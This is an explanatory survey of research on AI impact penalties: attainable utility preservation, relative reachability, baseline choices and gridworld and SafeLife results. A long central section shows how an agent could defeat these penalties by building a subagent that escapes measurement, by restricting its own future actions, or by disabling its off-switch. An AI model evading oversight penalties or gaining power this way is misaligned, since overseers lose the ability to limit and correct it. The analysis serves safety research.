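Taken literally, this formula can miss a large change. With billions of variables, every complete set of values is extremely improbable, so an AI could replace one broad range of futures with an entirely different, equally broad range without changing any single probability by much. Adding up all the differences instead of taking the largest would catch this case, and Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could work. They also offer several other measures, including one based on whether knowing that the AI is on makes a difference to any of a large set of utility functions.

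### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what the agent could still achieve instead of listing features of the world. They expect designers to get the reward function wrong at first and correct it later, but a correction comes too late if the robot has already wrecked the equipment. They argue that if an agent stays able to pursue many different goals, it will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even though nobody has managed to write that goal down.

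The designer first chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*′. These need not describe anything people want, and in the experiments a computer drew them at random. For each one the agent estimates *Q*, the discounted total it could collect if it took action *a* now and then followed the best policy for *R*′. It makes the same estimate for ∅, the action of doing nothing for one step. The difference between the two estimates shows how far the action raises or lowers the agent's ability to pursue *R*′, and the penalty adds up the sizes of these differences:

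$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{R'}\left|Q_{R'}(s,a)-Q_{R'}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Multiplying an auxiliary reward function by ten leaves its best policy the same but makes its contribution to the penalty ten times larger. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a scale, usually the total the agent could collect across all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. The weight λ then sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward *R*:

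$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)},\qquad \text{Scale}(s)=\sum_{R'}Q_{R'}(s,\varnothing)$$

For example, suppose a robot is in a small gridworld, a simulated room made of two rows of three squares. It starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, and a vase stands between them. The direct route takes two steps and breaks the vase, while the detour along the bottom row takes four. There are three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 for every step in which it holds, and γ is 0.9. The table gives *Q* for each possible first move.

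| Auxiliary goal | Wait | Enter the vase's square | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase is intact | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Robot is in the top right corner | 7.29 | 8.10 | 6.56 |
| Robot is in the bottom left corner | 8.10 | 7.29 | 9.00 |
| Penalty | 0 | 10.62 | 1.63 |
| Penalty divided by scale (25.39) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

If the task gives a single reward of 1 on arrival, and the later steps incur penalties in the same way, the direct route has a value of 0.81 − 0.51λ and the detour has a value of 0.66 − 0.22λ. The robot takes the detour once λ exceeds about 0.52. When λ is above about 3, both values are negative, and the robot stays where it is.

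The vase's protection comes almost entirely from the goal about the vase. With only the two goals about the robot's position, the first move would incur a penalty of 1.62 towards the vase and 1.63 away from it, and the robot would break the vase at any weight that let it move at all. Random reward functions can still protect the vase in a world this small, because a function that gives every state its own random reward almost always gives a state with an intact vase a different reward from the same state with a broken one.

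AUP's penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of a robot that is about to be shut down. The robot will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so disabling its off-switch increases its abilities compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Counting gains also makes AUP a candidate for limiting power.

### Relative reachability

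Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the states an agent can get to instead of the goals it can pursue. If the agent needs *N* steps to get from state *x* to state *y*, the reachability ρ(*x*; *y*) is γ to the power *N*, and it is 0 if there is no route. Their penalty compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *s*′ and averages the losses over all the states in the set *S*:

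$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\{\rho(s';y)-\rho(s;y),\,0\}$$

The room with the vase has eleven possible states, five with the vase intact and six with it broken. If γ is 1, so that only whether a route exists matters, the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45, for breaking the vase and zero for taking the detour.

An older, simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld where a robot has to push a box out of its way. The robot can't exactly restore the earlier arrangement whichever way it pushes the box, so the simple measure gave it no reason to avoid jamming the box into a corner. Relative reachability did, because more states become unreachable when the box is stuck.

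When a penalty averages over all states, each further breakage adds less to it. In a room with many vases, breaking the first makes about half of all states unreachable and breaking the second brings this to three quarters, but breaking the tenth adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. Somebody who cares equally about every vase would want every breakage to add the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, and learning the weights from human feedback.

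AUP more or less turns into relative reachability when it has one auxiliary goal for each state ("be in this state") and penalizes only losses. Exact relative reachability needs an estimate for every pair of states, which is impossible outside very small worlds, while AUP needs one *Q* function for each auxiliary goal.

### Sushi, vases and winding roads

Both penalties depend on the baseline. The agent's starting state is an obvious choice, but it means the agent is also penalized for changes caused by other people and natural processes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt on its way to its goal.

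The inaction baseline, like Armstrong and Levinstein's world without the AI, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is whole. After collecting its reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

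The AUP formula uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced. Under this baseline, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so it incurs the penalty for the rescue only once and gains nothing by undoing it.

Comparing outcomes after a single step misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and it smashes two steps later, the vase is still whole right after the action, and by the time it breaks, the break is part of what would happen anyway. The same problem arises when a robot can disable its off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which is worth 250 in total at a discount factor of 0.996, and the robot has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so doing nothing looks almost as good for staying on as disabling the switch now.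 Turner and colleagues put the penalty at 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250.

The remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent uses a model of its environment to simulate two futures. In one it acts and then does nothing, and in the other it does nothing from the start. The vase smashes in only one of these futures, and the robot shuts down in only one. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later moments so that harm at any later time is counted.

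Penalties measured against a baseline of doing nothing still go wrong in some cases. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash at almost any moment. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, an agent driving the car would then pay no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled the coffee too. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it only makes sense for driving. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add that some offsetting is welcome, as when a robot that opened a door to fetch groceries closes it again. People can distinguish this from smashing a vase after rescuing it, but in the formula both are a return to the baseline.

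### Results in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, each with one side effect the agent should avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its performance score without its knowledge. They used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions, a λ of 0.67 and 6,000 training episodes of at most 20 steps. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

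| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP without a model or rollouts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
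| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Relative reachability used the inaction baseline here and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the table is better evidence for those two design choices than for using auxiliary goals instead of reachable states. In the crate test, as few as five random reward functions were enough. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue anything else. A designer can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job.

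Krakovna and colleagues scored each test from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, averaged over 20 runs. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test. With the starting-state baseline, AUP and relative reachability lowered the sushi score to 0. Discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline lowered the vase score to 0. A badly designed penalty can therefore cause harm that the agent would mostly have avoided without one. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well on the sushi, vase and box tests. However, the researchers chose each penalty's weight based on the agent's score on the hidden measure of good behaviour, which designers don't have when they don't know what might go wrong.

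The off-switch results depend on small details of the simulation. With the starting-state baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch, but none of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested with that baseline had this effect. With the inaction baseline, penalties on losses made the agent disable the switch, but penalties on all changes did not. Krakovna and colleagues note that this pattern disappears in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues, although most people would say the agent is "being stopped" in both gridworlds.

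### From dozens of states to billions

Gridworlds have dozens of states, and each of these levels has one possible side effect. SafeLife, a game that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built to study side effects, has billions of states. It takes place on a large grid where cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, under the rules of Conway's Game of Life. An agent can set off changes that spread just by walking past a pattern. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley judged that relative reachability and AUP both needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

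*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP there a year later. The agents earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward function ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Each agent trained for five or six million steps on sets of eight randomly generated levels.

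Learning 30 random goals would have taken far too long in such a large world, so the researchers used one. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into a single number, without anyone choosing what the number should represent. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

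| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | somewhat higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Building among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. With a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in two of the three tasks where little else moved, but it earned less reward in all three. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

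The explanation for these results is less certain than the results themselves. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal was enough because the values of different goals rise and fall together, so destroying a pattern harms most of them. If so, more goals should have worked at least as well, but four or eight did worse than one, which surprised the researchers. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of training levels. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

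### A penalty for language-model agents

Little work seems to apply these penalties to recent AI agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty, but instead of *Q* values it compares the scores that several weaker models give to an action and to a cautious alternative. After each step, the method raises the penalty's weight if the agent did something undesirable and lowers it otherwise, until the rate of violations settles near a target the user sets.

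They tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which people have labelled ethical violations such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, fairness, trust and respect for autonomy. In one game, over ten 100-step runs, the violation rate without a penalty was 21.5 per cent and the average reward was 54. With a target violation rate of 15 per cent, violations fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, violations fell to 6.2 per cent and the reward fell to 39.5, close to the 35 that the agent earned by always taking the most cautious option. The method also kept violations near the target when weaker models oversaw a stronger coding agent.

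This is encouraging for AUP's general form, but it does not test AUP's idea about power, because the penalty does not measure what the agent could achieve. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run average and learns from past violations.

### Whether a penalty can do without human values

The overseers in that experiment applied explicitly ethical criteria, whereas Turner's work with random goals had suggested that a penalty could be useful without any information about what people value. Krakovna doubts this. A random goal in a gridworld concerns crates and vases because the world contains little else. In the real world, she argues, most random goals would depend on things like the positions of air molecules, so the penalty would mostly reflect changes nobody cares about. Coarser senses would keep the agent from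 detecting the molecules, but might also keep it from detecting a poisonous gas.

Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's that makes the same point about large objects. An AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Any measure that ranks these two outcomes correctly has to include something about what matters to people.

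Turner replied that such criticisms treat AUP as a measure of differences between states of the world, when it measures differences in what the agent can achieve. More resources help an agent achieve almost any goal, and being switched off stops it from achieving almost all goals. A large gain or loss of power should therefore change how well the agent can achieve even meaningless goals.

His reply is more convincing for power than for side effects. In the room with the vase, the two goals about the robot's position would have registered a shutdown immediately, but they did not protect the vase. Likewise, a penalty based on arbitrary goals might stop an agent from seizing a building but still let it destroy something irreplaceable inside, if the loss did not affect the agent's own options.

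Krakovna thinks an impact penalty is worthwhile if designing it is easier than the general problem of learning what people value. She does not think its independence from human values matters much in itself. She cites a method that learns from a room's initial state, where intact vases suggest that people have taken care not to break them. She also suggests auxiliary goals that reward a broad sample of the things people care about, with generalisation covering the rest. That is a reasonable standard for ordinary tasks, but in an extreme situation the agent may have to rely on what the designers left to generalisation.

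In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents attainable utility preservation (AUP) as a way to reduce an agent's impact, but writes that he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. AUP counts only what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent is still free to build a second agent whose abilities do not count.

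## How a subagent can satisfy the penalty and defeat its purpose

Armstrong worked through this loophole in 2020 in a series of posts on subagents, which are agents that another agent builds or programs. The clearest example is in *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could become powerful. A robot called A earns a reward of 1 for pressing a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. Every three squares, the corridor has an alcove with a glowing square at the back. A robot that steps on a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on. In this example, gaining that ability counts as becoming very powerful, and the designers want A to reach the blue button without it.

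The example uses AUP with one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 if A ever stands on the red button. No path leads to the button, so A can only get there by teleporting. A starts two steps from a teleporter and would land on the button on its third turn, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the auxiliary goal has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729. The value is 0.81 one step closer to the teleporter and 0.656 one step further away. The penalty compares each step with standing still, so it is 0.081 for a step closer and 0.073 for a step back, times the penalty's weight. So far the penalty works if its weight is high enough, because A then zigzags along the corridor, always two steps from one teleporter or another, and presses the blue button without ever being able to teleport.

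If the parts of a second robot are beside A, it can assemble them into a subagent without penalty. A stays two steps from the teleporter while it builds, and its quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter, so the auxiliary value remains 0.729. A then does nothing for the rest of the episode, which also incurs no penalty, while the subagent walks to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button.

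Suppose walking along the corridor takes 30 turns and building the subagent takes 10. The subagent needs three more turns, so it presses the button after 13 turns in total, and the discounted reward is 0.25 instead of 0.04. Any robot on the blue button earns the task reward. When a commenter raised this point, Armstrong answered that if A itself had to be there, the subagent could carry A after suitably crippling it.

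### What the formula leaves out

The value in the AUP formula is a maximum over the policies that A could follow, with everything else in the world, including the subagent's program, held fixed. This value is still 0.729 once the subagent can teleport, because A has not moved. The same calculation over the subagent's policies would give 0.9, since the subagent could be on the red button one turn later. Armstrong calls such a penalty indexical because it refers to one particular agent, much as "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

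Most people would say that A became far more powerful once it had a teleporting helper working towards its goal. In a comment on the post, Turner wrote that the agent can make the formal measurement of its power stop matching the powers it actually has, and he called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. He was hopeful that it could be fixed, because an agent's own power seemed to him like something a formula should be able to capture. He suspected a poor design choice more than a deep difficulty in specifying values.

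Penalizing losses of ability as well as gains does not solve the problem. If the penalty covers only gains, the subagent can take A apart. If it also covers losses, the subagent can first commit itself to teleporting to the red button whenever A asks. A never asks, but because it could, its measured ability does not fall.

### Building the subagent at no cost

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing, so once A does nothing, the penalty is zero, whatever the subagent does. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that in a deterministic world a subagent defeats every impact penalty that uses this baseline. A could incur a penalty only before and during the subagent's activation.

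*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how A can take those steps without incurring a penalty in a second gridworld, where the auxiliary goal is again a red button but a robot can walk to it. A builds the subagent without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and anything at all after that, and then attaches the legs. At every stage, A's fastest way to get the red button pressed is to walk there, and the walk is as long as before. The two idle turns prevent the subagent from helping or obstructing A at activation, when the penalty would reflect a change in A's prospects.

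Armstrong's general version assumes that A can build the subagent in a single action, and that the subagent can see which policy A follows. On the turn after its creation, the subagent checks whether A has switched to the best policy for some auxiliary goal *R*. If so, it dismantles itself, and otherwise it gets on with its own plan. The formula for *Q* assumes that A makes exactly this switch after the action under assessment. In the calculation, therefore, the subagent always disappears before it can make a difference:

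$$Q_R(s,\text{build})=Q_R(s,\varnothing)\quad\text{for every auxiliary goal }R$$

Every term of the penalty is then zero. The construction works only if the subagent's plan serves no auxiliary goal better than A could have alone. Otherwise A's best policy for that goal would be to leave the subagent running, and *Q* would rise.

Volkswagen's diesel cars exploited emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected laboratory test conditions and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. The subagent behaves well under the conditions that the formula uses to assess A, but those conditions never occur in practice because A does not pursue the auxiliary goals.

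Armstrong thought the assumption about building was the most open to criticism, since real construction takes many steps and each one could trigger the penalty. Parts use up resources that A could have used for other things, and a half-built machine may get in A's way. A would have to settle the robot's program early and make it hard to change, because a nearly finished robot that A could still reprogram might itself be a gain in power. Armstrong argued that a superintelligent agent should usually manage such a construction because nobody had proved it impossible, which is a weak argument by itself.

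Armstrong also argued that the penalty may give A a reason to build a subagent even when the task does not. Almost any useful action shifts A's prospects for many goals by uneven amounts, and so carries some penalty. A subagent that can help or hinder A as needed can hold those prospects steady more precisely than ordinary actions can. The total penalty doesn't have to be zero, only lower than for A's other ways of doing the task. Armstrong worked out these cases on paper, so they show that the formula has a loophole but are not evidence that a trained agent would find it.

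### Rollouts catch part of the problem

Researchers added inaction rollouts to impact penalties to catch delayed effects, which include whatever a subagent does after waiting two turns. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* considers rollouts in which A follows any fixed policy, not only inaction, after the action being assessed. If the policy has A do something other than wait, the subagent can use this to distinguish the simulation from reality. It is programmed to protect A's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals as long as A follows the rollout policy, and to act freely once A departs from it. In reality A stays still, so A departs from the policy as soon as the policy calls for a move.

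The trick fails when the rollout policy is to do nothing, as in the version that Turner and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues used. A then behaves the same way in the simulation and in reality, so the subagent can't tell them apart. In Armstrong's first version of the argument, A spun on the spot to show that it was not in the simulation. A commenter pointed out that the spin would itself incur a penalty, because the subagent would be running around in the simulated future after a spin but not in the one after waiting. Armstrong then corrected the post.

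With inaction rollouts, the stepwise baseline effectively becomes an inaction baseline that starts when A creates the subagent. This fixes the worst failure, because the subagent's later behaviour affects the penalty again. What the penalty allows the subagent to do then depends on how the inaction baseline handles subagents.

### Freedom with some limits

In the gridworld with the reachable red button, A starts eight steps from that button, so its ability in the inaction baseline is always 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Two corridors lead to the blue button. The short one takes 9 turns and passes beside the red button, where A's ability would be 0.9. The winding one takes 28 turns and keeps A at least eight steps from the red button.

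In the first case, the penalty covers only gains in ability. If its weight is high, A takes the winding corridor and collects a discounted reward of 0.05. If A instead spent five turns building a subagent, the subagent would walk down the short corridor and arrive on turn 14, for a reward of 0.23. When the subagent passes the red button, A is still eight steps away and A's measured ability is still 0.43. Building the subagent is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

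A must give up control of the subagent for this to work. If the subagent obeyed when A shouted "go south", A could get the red button pressed in one turn, so A's measured ability would rise to 0.9 and it would incur the penalty. A penalty meant to keep an agent's power low therefore gives the agent a reason to release a machine that will not take its orders.

The penalty can still constrain the subagent, however. If we move the red button into the short corridor, anyone who takes that route has to step on it. A's best policy for the auxiliary goal is then to wait for the subagent to walk onto the button, and A's measured ability rises to 1 as the subagent gets close. The subagent has to take the long route to avoid the penalty.

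Armstrong then changes the auxiliary goal slightly, so that it gives a reward only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can now take the short route, pause on the button for one extra turn and walk on, since the penalty restricts only what it actually does, not what it could do. A would incur the penalty if it did this itself, because its ability to earn the auxiliary reward rises as it approaches the button, whether or not it intends to earn it.

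In the teleporter world, the remaining restriction is almost useless, because it forbids the subagent to press the red button but still allows it to learn to teleport. The button was never connected to anything. The designers chose it only because a robot would need to be able to teleport to reach it.

### Gaining power and losing it

Penalties on losing power work better. For these, Armstrong moves the red button to 15 steps from A, which gives A an ability of about 0.21. The penalty now applies when A's ability falls below that level. A can build a subagent, but this time it has to give the subagent its own legs.

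If A does so and the subagent doesn't obey A, A has no control over whether the red button gets pressed. If the subagent never presses it, A's ability drops to zero. If the subagent presses it within 15 turns, the button has given its one reward, and A's ability is zero from then on. A can avoid the penalty only with an obedient subagent, which it could still send to press the button. But A has then kept the ability that the penalty is meant to preserve, so the penalty has served its purpose.

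AUP penalises changes in either direction, so A has to satisfy both requirements. Armstrong compares this with carrying little cash but having a bank card that would let him withdraw more. In the gridworld where A starts eight steps from the red button, a subagent with the only pair of legs could stay within eight squares of the button and, whenever A ordered it to go there, take exactly eight turns to arrive. A's measured ability would then stay at 0.43.

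In the most extreme arrangement, A sits in a box inside the subagent. The subagent will follow A's orders in certain circumstances that will never arise. This keeps A's measured ability at the right level but leaves the subagent free to gather power. Armstrong describes this subagent as simply A with fewer restrictions.

His summary in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* distinguishes penalties by whether they refer to a particular agent and by which direction of change they count. The first table shows whether a subagent neutralises each kind.

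| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | yes | no |
| The agent's losses of ability | yes | no |
| The agent's gains in ability | yes | mostly |

The "yes" entries apply to the stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts. The second table covers three particular proposals under the inaction baseline.

| Proposal | Can A build a subagent? | Does this neutralise the penalty in practice? |
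|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | yes | no |
| Relative reachability | yes | no |
| AUP | probably | mostly |

Armstrong's "twenty billion questions" penalty compares the expected values of a great many variables with their values in the baseline state. The variables are similar to those on his and Levinstein's list, which includes the air pressure in Dhaka. The penalty rises by the same amount whether A or a subagent changes the variables.

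Relative reachability and AUP give different results mainly because relative reachability counts only losses, and less because it uses states while AUP uses goals. A version of relative reachability that also counted gains would have the same weakness as AUP. But Armstrong thinks the result damages AUP more, because AUP was meant to limit the agent's power, whereas relative reachability was meant to ensure the agent kept enough power to reach many states.

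### Evading the penalty without a helper

Using a subagent is one example of a more general way to evade these penalties. The penalties depend on what the agent could do in the future, so an agent can lower them by restricting its own future actions. If A can make itself unable to turn while it walks, it can go down the short corridor past the red button without incurring the penalty, because it could not step aside and press the button at any point.

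Armstrong worked out another case under the stepwise baseline, with a penalty on both gains and losses. A robot starts seven steps from a red button. The direct route to a blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one. The red button gives an auxiliary reward of 1, the blue button gives a task reward of 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The walk earns a discounted task reward of 0.86. Penalties subtract 0.50, half for approaching the red button and half for moving away, leaving 0.36.

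Suppose the robot can also block itself from moving south for 40 turns, without using up a turn. The red button lies to the south, so the robot could then reach it no earlier than turn 43. Blocking lowers the robot's ability to press the button from 0.48 to 0.01, which incurs a single penalty of 0.47. After that, the robot's position makes no difference to when it could press the button, so the walk incurs no penalty and the total is 0.39. The robot therefore does better by blocking itself, even though it was never going to press the red button.

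The formula is right to count some self-imposed restrictions as a loss of power. A person who throws away the key to a gun cabinet does have less power than before, and designers might want an agent to restrict itself in a similar way. But the robot gives up only the moves that the auxiliary goal happens to measure, and keeps all the others. A larger set of auxiliary goals makes a harmless-looking restriction harder to find, since it has to hold the agent's measured ability steady for all of them at once. An intelligent subagent can help A do this by responding differently to each goal that A might pursue.

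### Choosing auxiliary goals that a subagent would trip

Krakovna, in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, argued that the problem was less serious than it seemed. A stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, so in her view its failures should not be blamed on subagents. With inaction rollouts, A can avoid the penalty only for subagents that never achieve any of the auxiliary goals, and the designer chooses those goals. For example, one auxiliary goal could reward being in any state except the one just before A built the subagent. The world stays in that state if A builds nothing and waits, but leaves it if A builds a subagent that then does anything, so A incurs a penalty for building one that acts.

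Armstrong replied that this would require identifying what a subagent is in general, a problem he thought unsolved and probably unsolvable. Krakovna answered that the designer only needs to be able to recognise the starting state. She seems right about that, but her proposal no longer serves AUP's purpose. Her auxiliary goal responds to every lasting change, whether A reads a book, moves a chair or builds a robot, so it measures how much happens rather than how much power anyone has. Krakovna herself said the resulting penalty would reflect whatever impact the subagent actually causes. It might stop a subagent from doing great damage, but the penalty would be small if the subagent quietly acquired the means to do it.

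Armstrong also pointed out that, to deter A from building the subagent, the penalty for building it must exceed the penalty for A's other ways of doing the task, since the designers will have set the penalty's weight low enough for A to do something. Krakovna conceded that a subagent can be an advantage under rollouts. On a winding road, the stepwise baseline penalises the driver repeatedly for turning the wheel, because doing nothing would mean a crash. An agent that hands over to a subagent avoids these repeated penalties.

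A similar disagreement followed *Appendix*. Flo, who summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter, thought that the subagent would be committed to balancing out any change in A's abilities. Armstrong disagreed, writing that the subagent shares A's goal, including the penalty term, but that the term covers only A's abilities and so constrains the subagent only mildly. Flo then asked why the constraint was mild, since weakening A, for instance, should have given A a large penalty when it built the subagent. Armstrong later added that the subagent need not be constrained at all after its first action. That is correct for the stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts, but with them Flo's view is closer to the truth, because the subagent has to keep A's prospects level for as long as A does nothing.

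### Counting the subagent's power

One possible fix is to add the subagent's abilities to A's, since the subagent could turn south when it stands beside the red button, and A could have programmed it to do so. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* objects that "could" has no clear meaning here. A might build a machine that has no policies to choose between and just rolls straight ahead, or even push a boulder down the short corridor. It makes no sense to calculate what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. The subagent's program determines where it goes, just as momentum does for the boulder, so a formula that treats them differently needs a definition of an agent. People can easily tell boulders from robots, but A would be free to build something in between.

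Another commenter on the post suggested that the penalty fails because it does not distinguish between subagents and humans. AUP subtracts what A could achieve after doing nothing, so whatever other agents do for the auxiliary goals cancels out. Dropping the subtraction would make A responsible for everything that happens, which would give it a reason to stop people from getting too good at an auxiliary goal. The commenter compared this to two parents whose son breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including the son's age, and the commenter doubted that a short formula could replace the complicated rules people use to decide.

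Turner rejected the comparison. He called responsibility a red herring in impact measurement and pointed out that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. But the agent could not build other agents in those environments, so the results provide no evidence about subagents.

### Turner's revised penalty

Turner proposed dropping the separate auxiliary goals and instead penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve its task reward *R*, because an agent usually gains power in order to do better at its own goal. A subagent can keep A's ability to reach a red button constant while A becomes much better at achieving *R*, but the new penalty applies to that improvement itself.

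He made three further changes. The penalty ignores the reward for the current step, so that the agent can collect rewards without being charged for them. It counts only increases. And its scale is the amount that the agent would lose by idling for one turn:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[V_R(s')\mid s,a\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[V_R(s')\mid s,\varnothing\right],\ 0\right\}}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

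Here *s*′ is the next state. If idling loses nothing, the denominator is zero and the agent does nothing. In the gridworld with an off-switch, the original penalty without rollouts let the agent disable the switch at any weight λ up to 1, but with the new penalty it did so only at weights up to 0.125.

This removes the difference between the auxiliary goals and the agent's own, but the penalty still compares acting with doing nothing, and Armstrong soon found a subagent that exploits that comparison. Suppose A needs ten turns to build a subagent that can then finish the task in five. A programs the subagent to behave differently depending on when it is completed. If A works without a break, the subagent holds A back for one turn before starting the task, and finishes on turn 16. If A pauses for one turn during construction, the subagent starts as soon as it is complete, and also finishes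 on turn 16. A's prospects for *R* are therefore the same whether it works or idles on a given turn, so the penalty for working is zero. Once the subagent exists, A does nothing and so incurs no penalty.

Turner included the counterexample in his own post and basically accepted Armstrong's diagnosis that AUP fails if an agent can add arbitrary restrictions to its future actions. He did not think the problem was fatal, because critics had said AUP was finished before, and the cause had usually been a fixable design choice. But he admitted that none of his other improvements had fixed this problem, and he later thought it somewhat more likely than not that no clean solution exists.

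The revision also loses some of the original penalty's ability to catch side effects. Krakovna objected that the new penalty could not prevent them even in principle. Turner agreed that it was wildly inappropriate for problems like those in SafeLife, but he was aiming at superintelligent agents, for which he thought the pursuit of power might be the main danger. Krakovna was not convinced, and gave the example of an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. The AI would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, since that does not help it design viruses. A penalty based on random auxiliary goals would have had some chance of registering the disaster.

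Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the idea behind the revision was clear enough to formalise. He asked how anyone could optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager whose employer wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah said he could follow such an order only because it listed what was forbidden, and even then he did not know whether he could repair a broken machine, make staff work longer hours or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner thought these were good questions and had no answer ready.

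## What happens to a goal when the model of the world changes

Once A can build a subagent, the designers of the penalty have to decide whether "power" means what A could do itself or everything that works towards A's goal. Armstrong thinks designers will face a choice like this sooner or later with most goals. People state a goal in terms of features, the variables they use to describe the world, such as temperature, money or "is a human". When those features break down, the goal no longer has a clear meaning. Armstrong calls this model splintering in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan.

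### A corridor that turns out to be longer

Peter de Blanc had described the problem a decade earlier, as an "ontological crisis", in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. In its ontology, its list of what exists and what states things can be in, the movement of atoms determines temperature. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the new ontology at all. The agent can't make plans until it works out what its goal now refers to.

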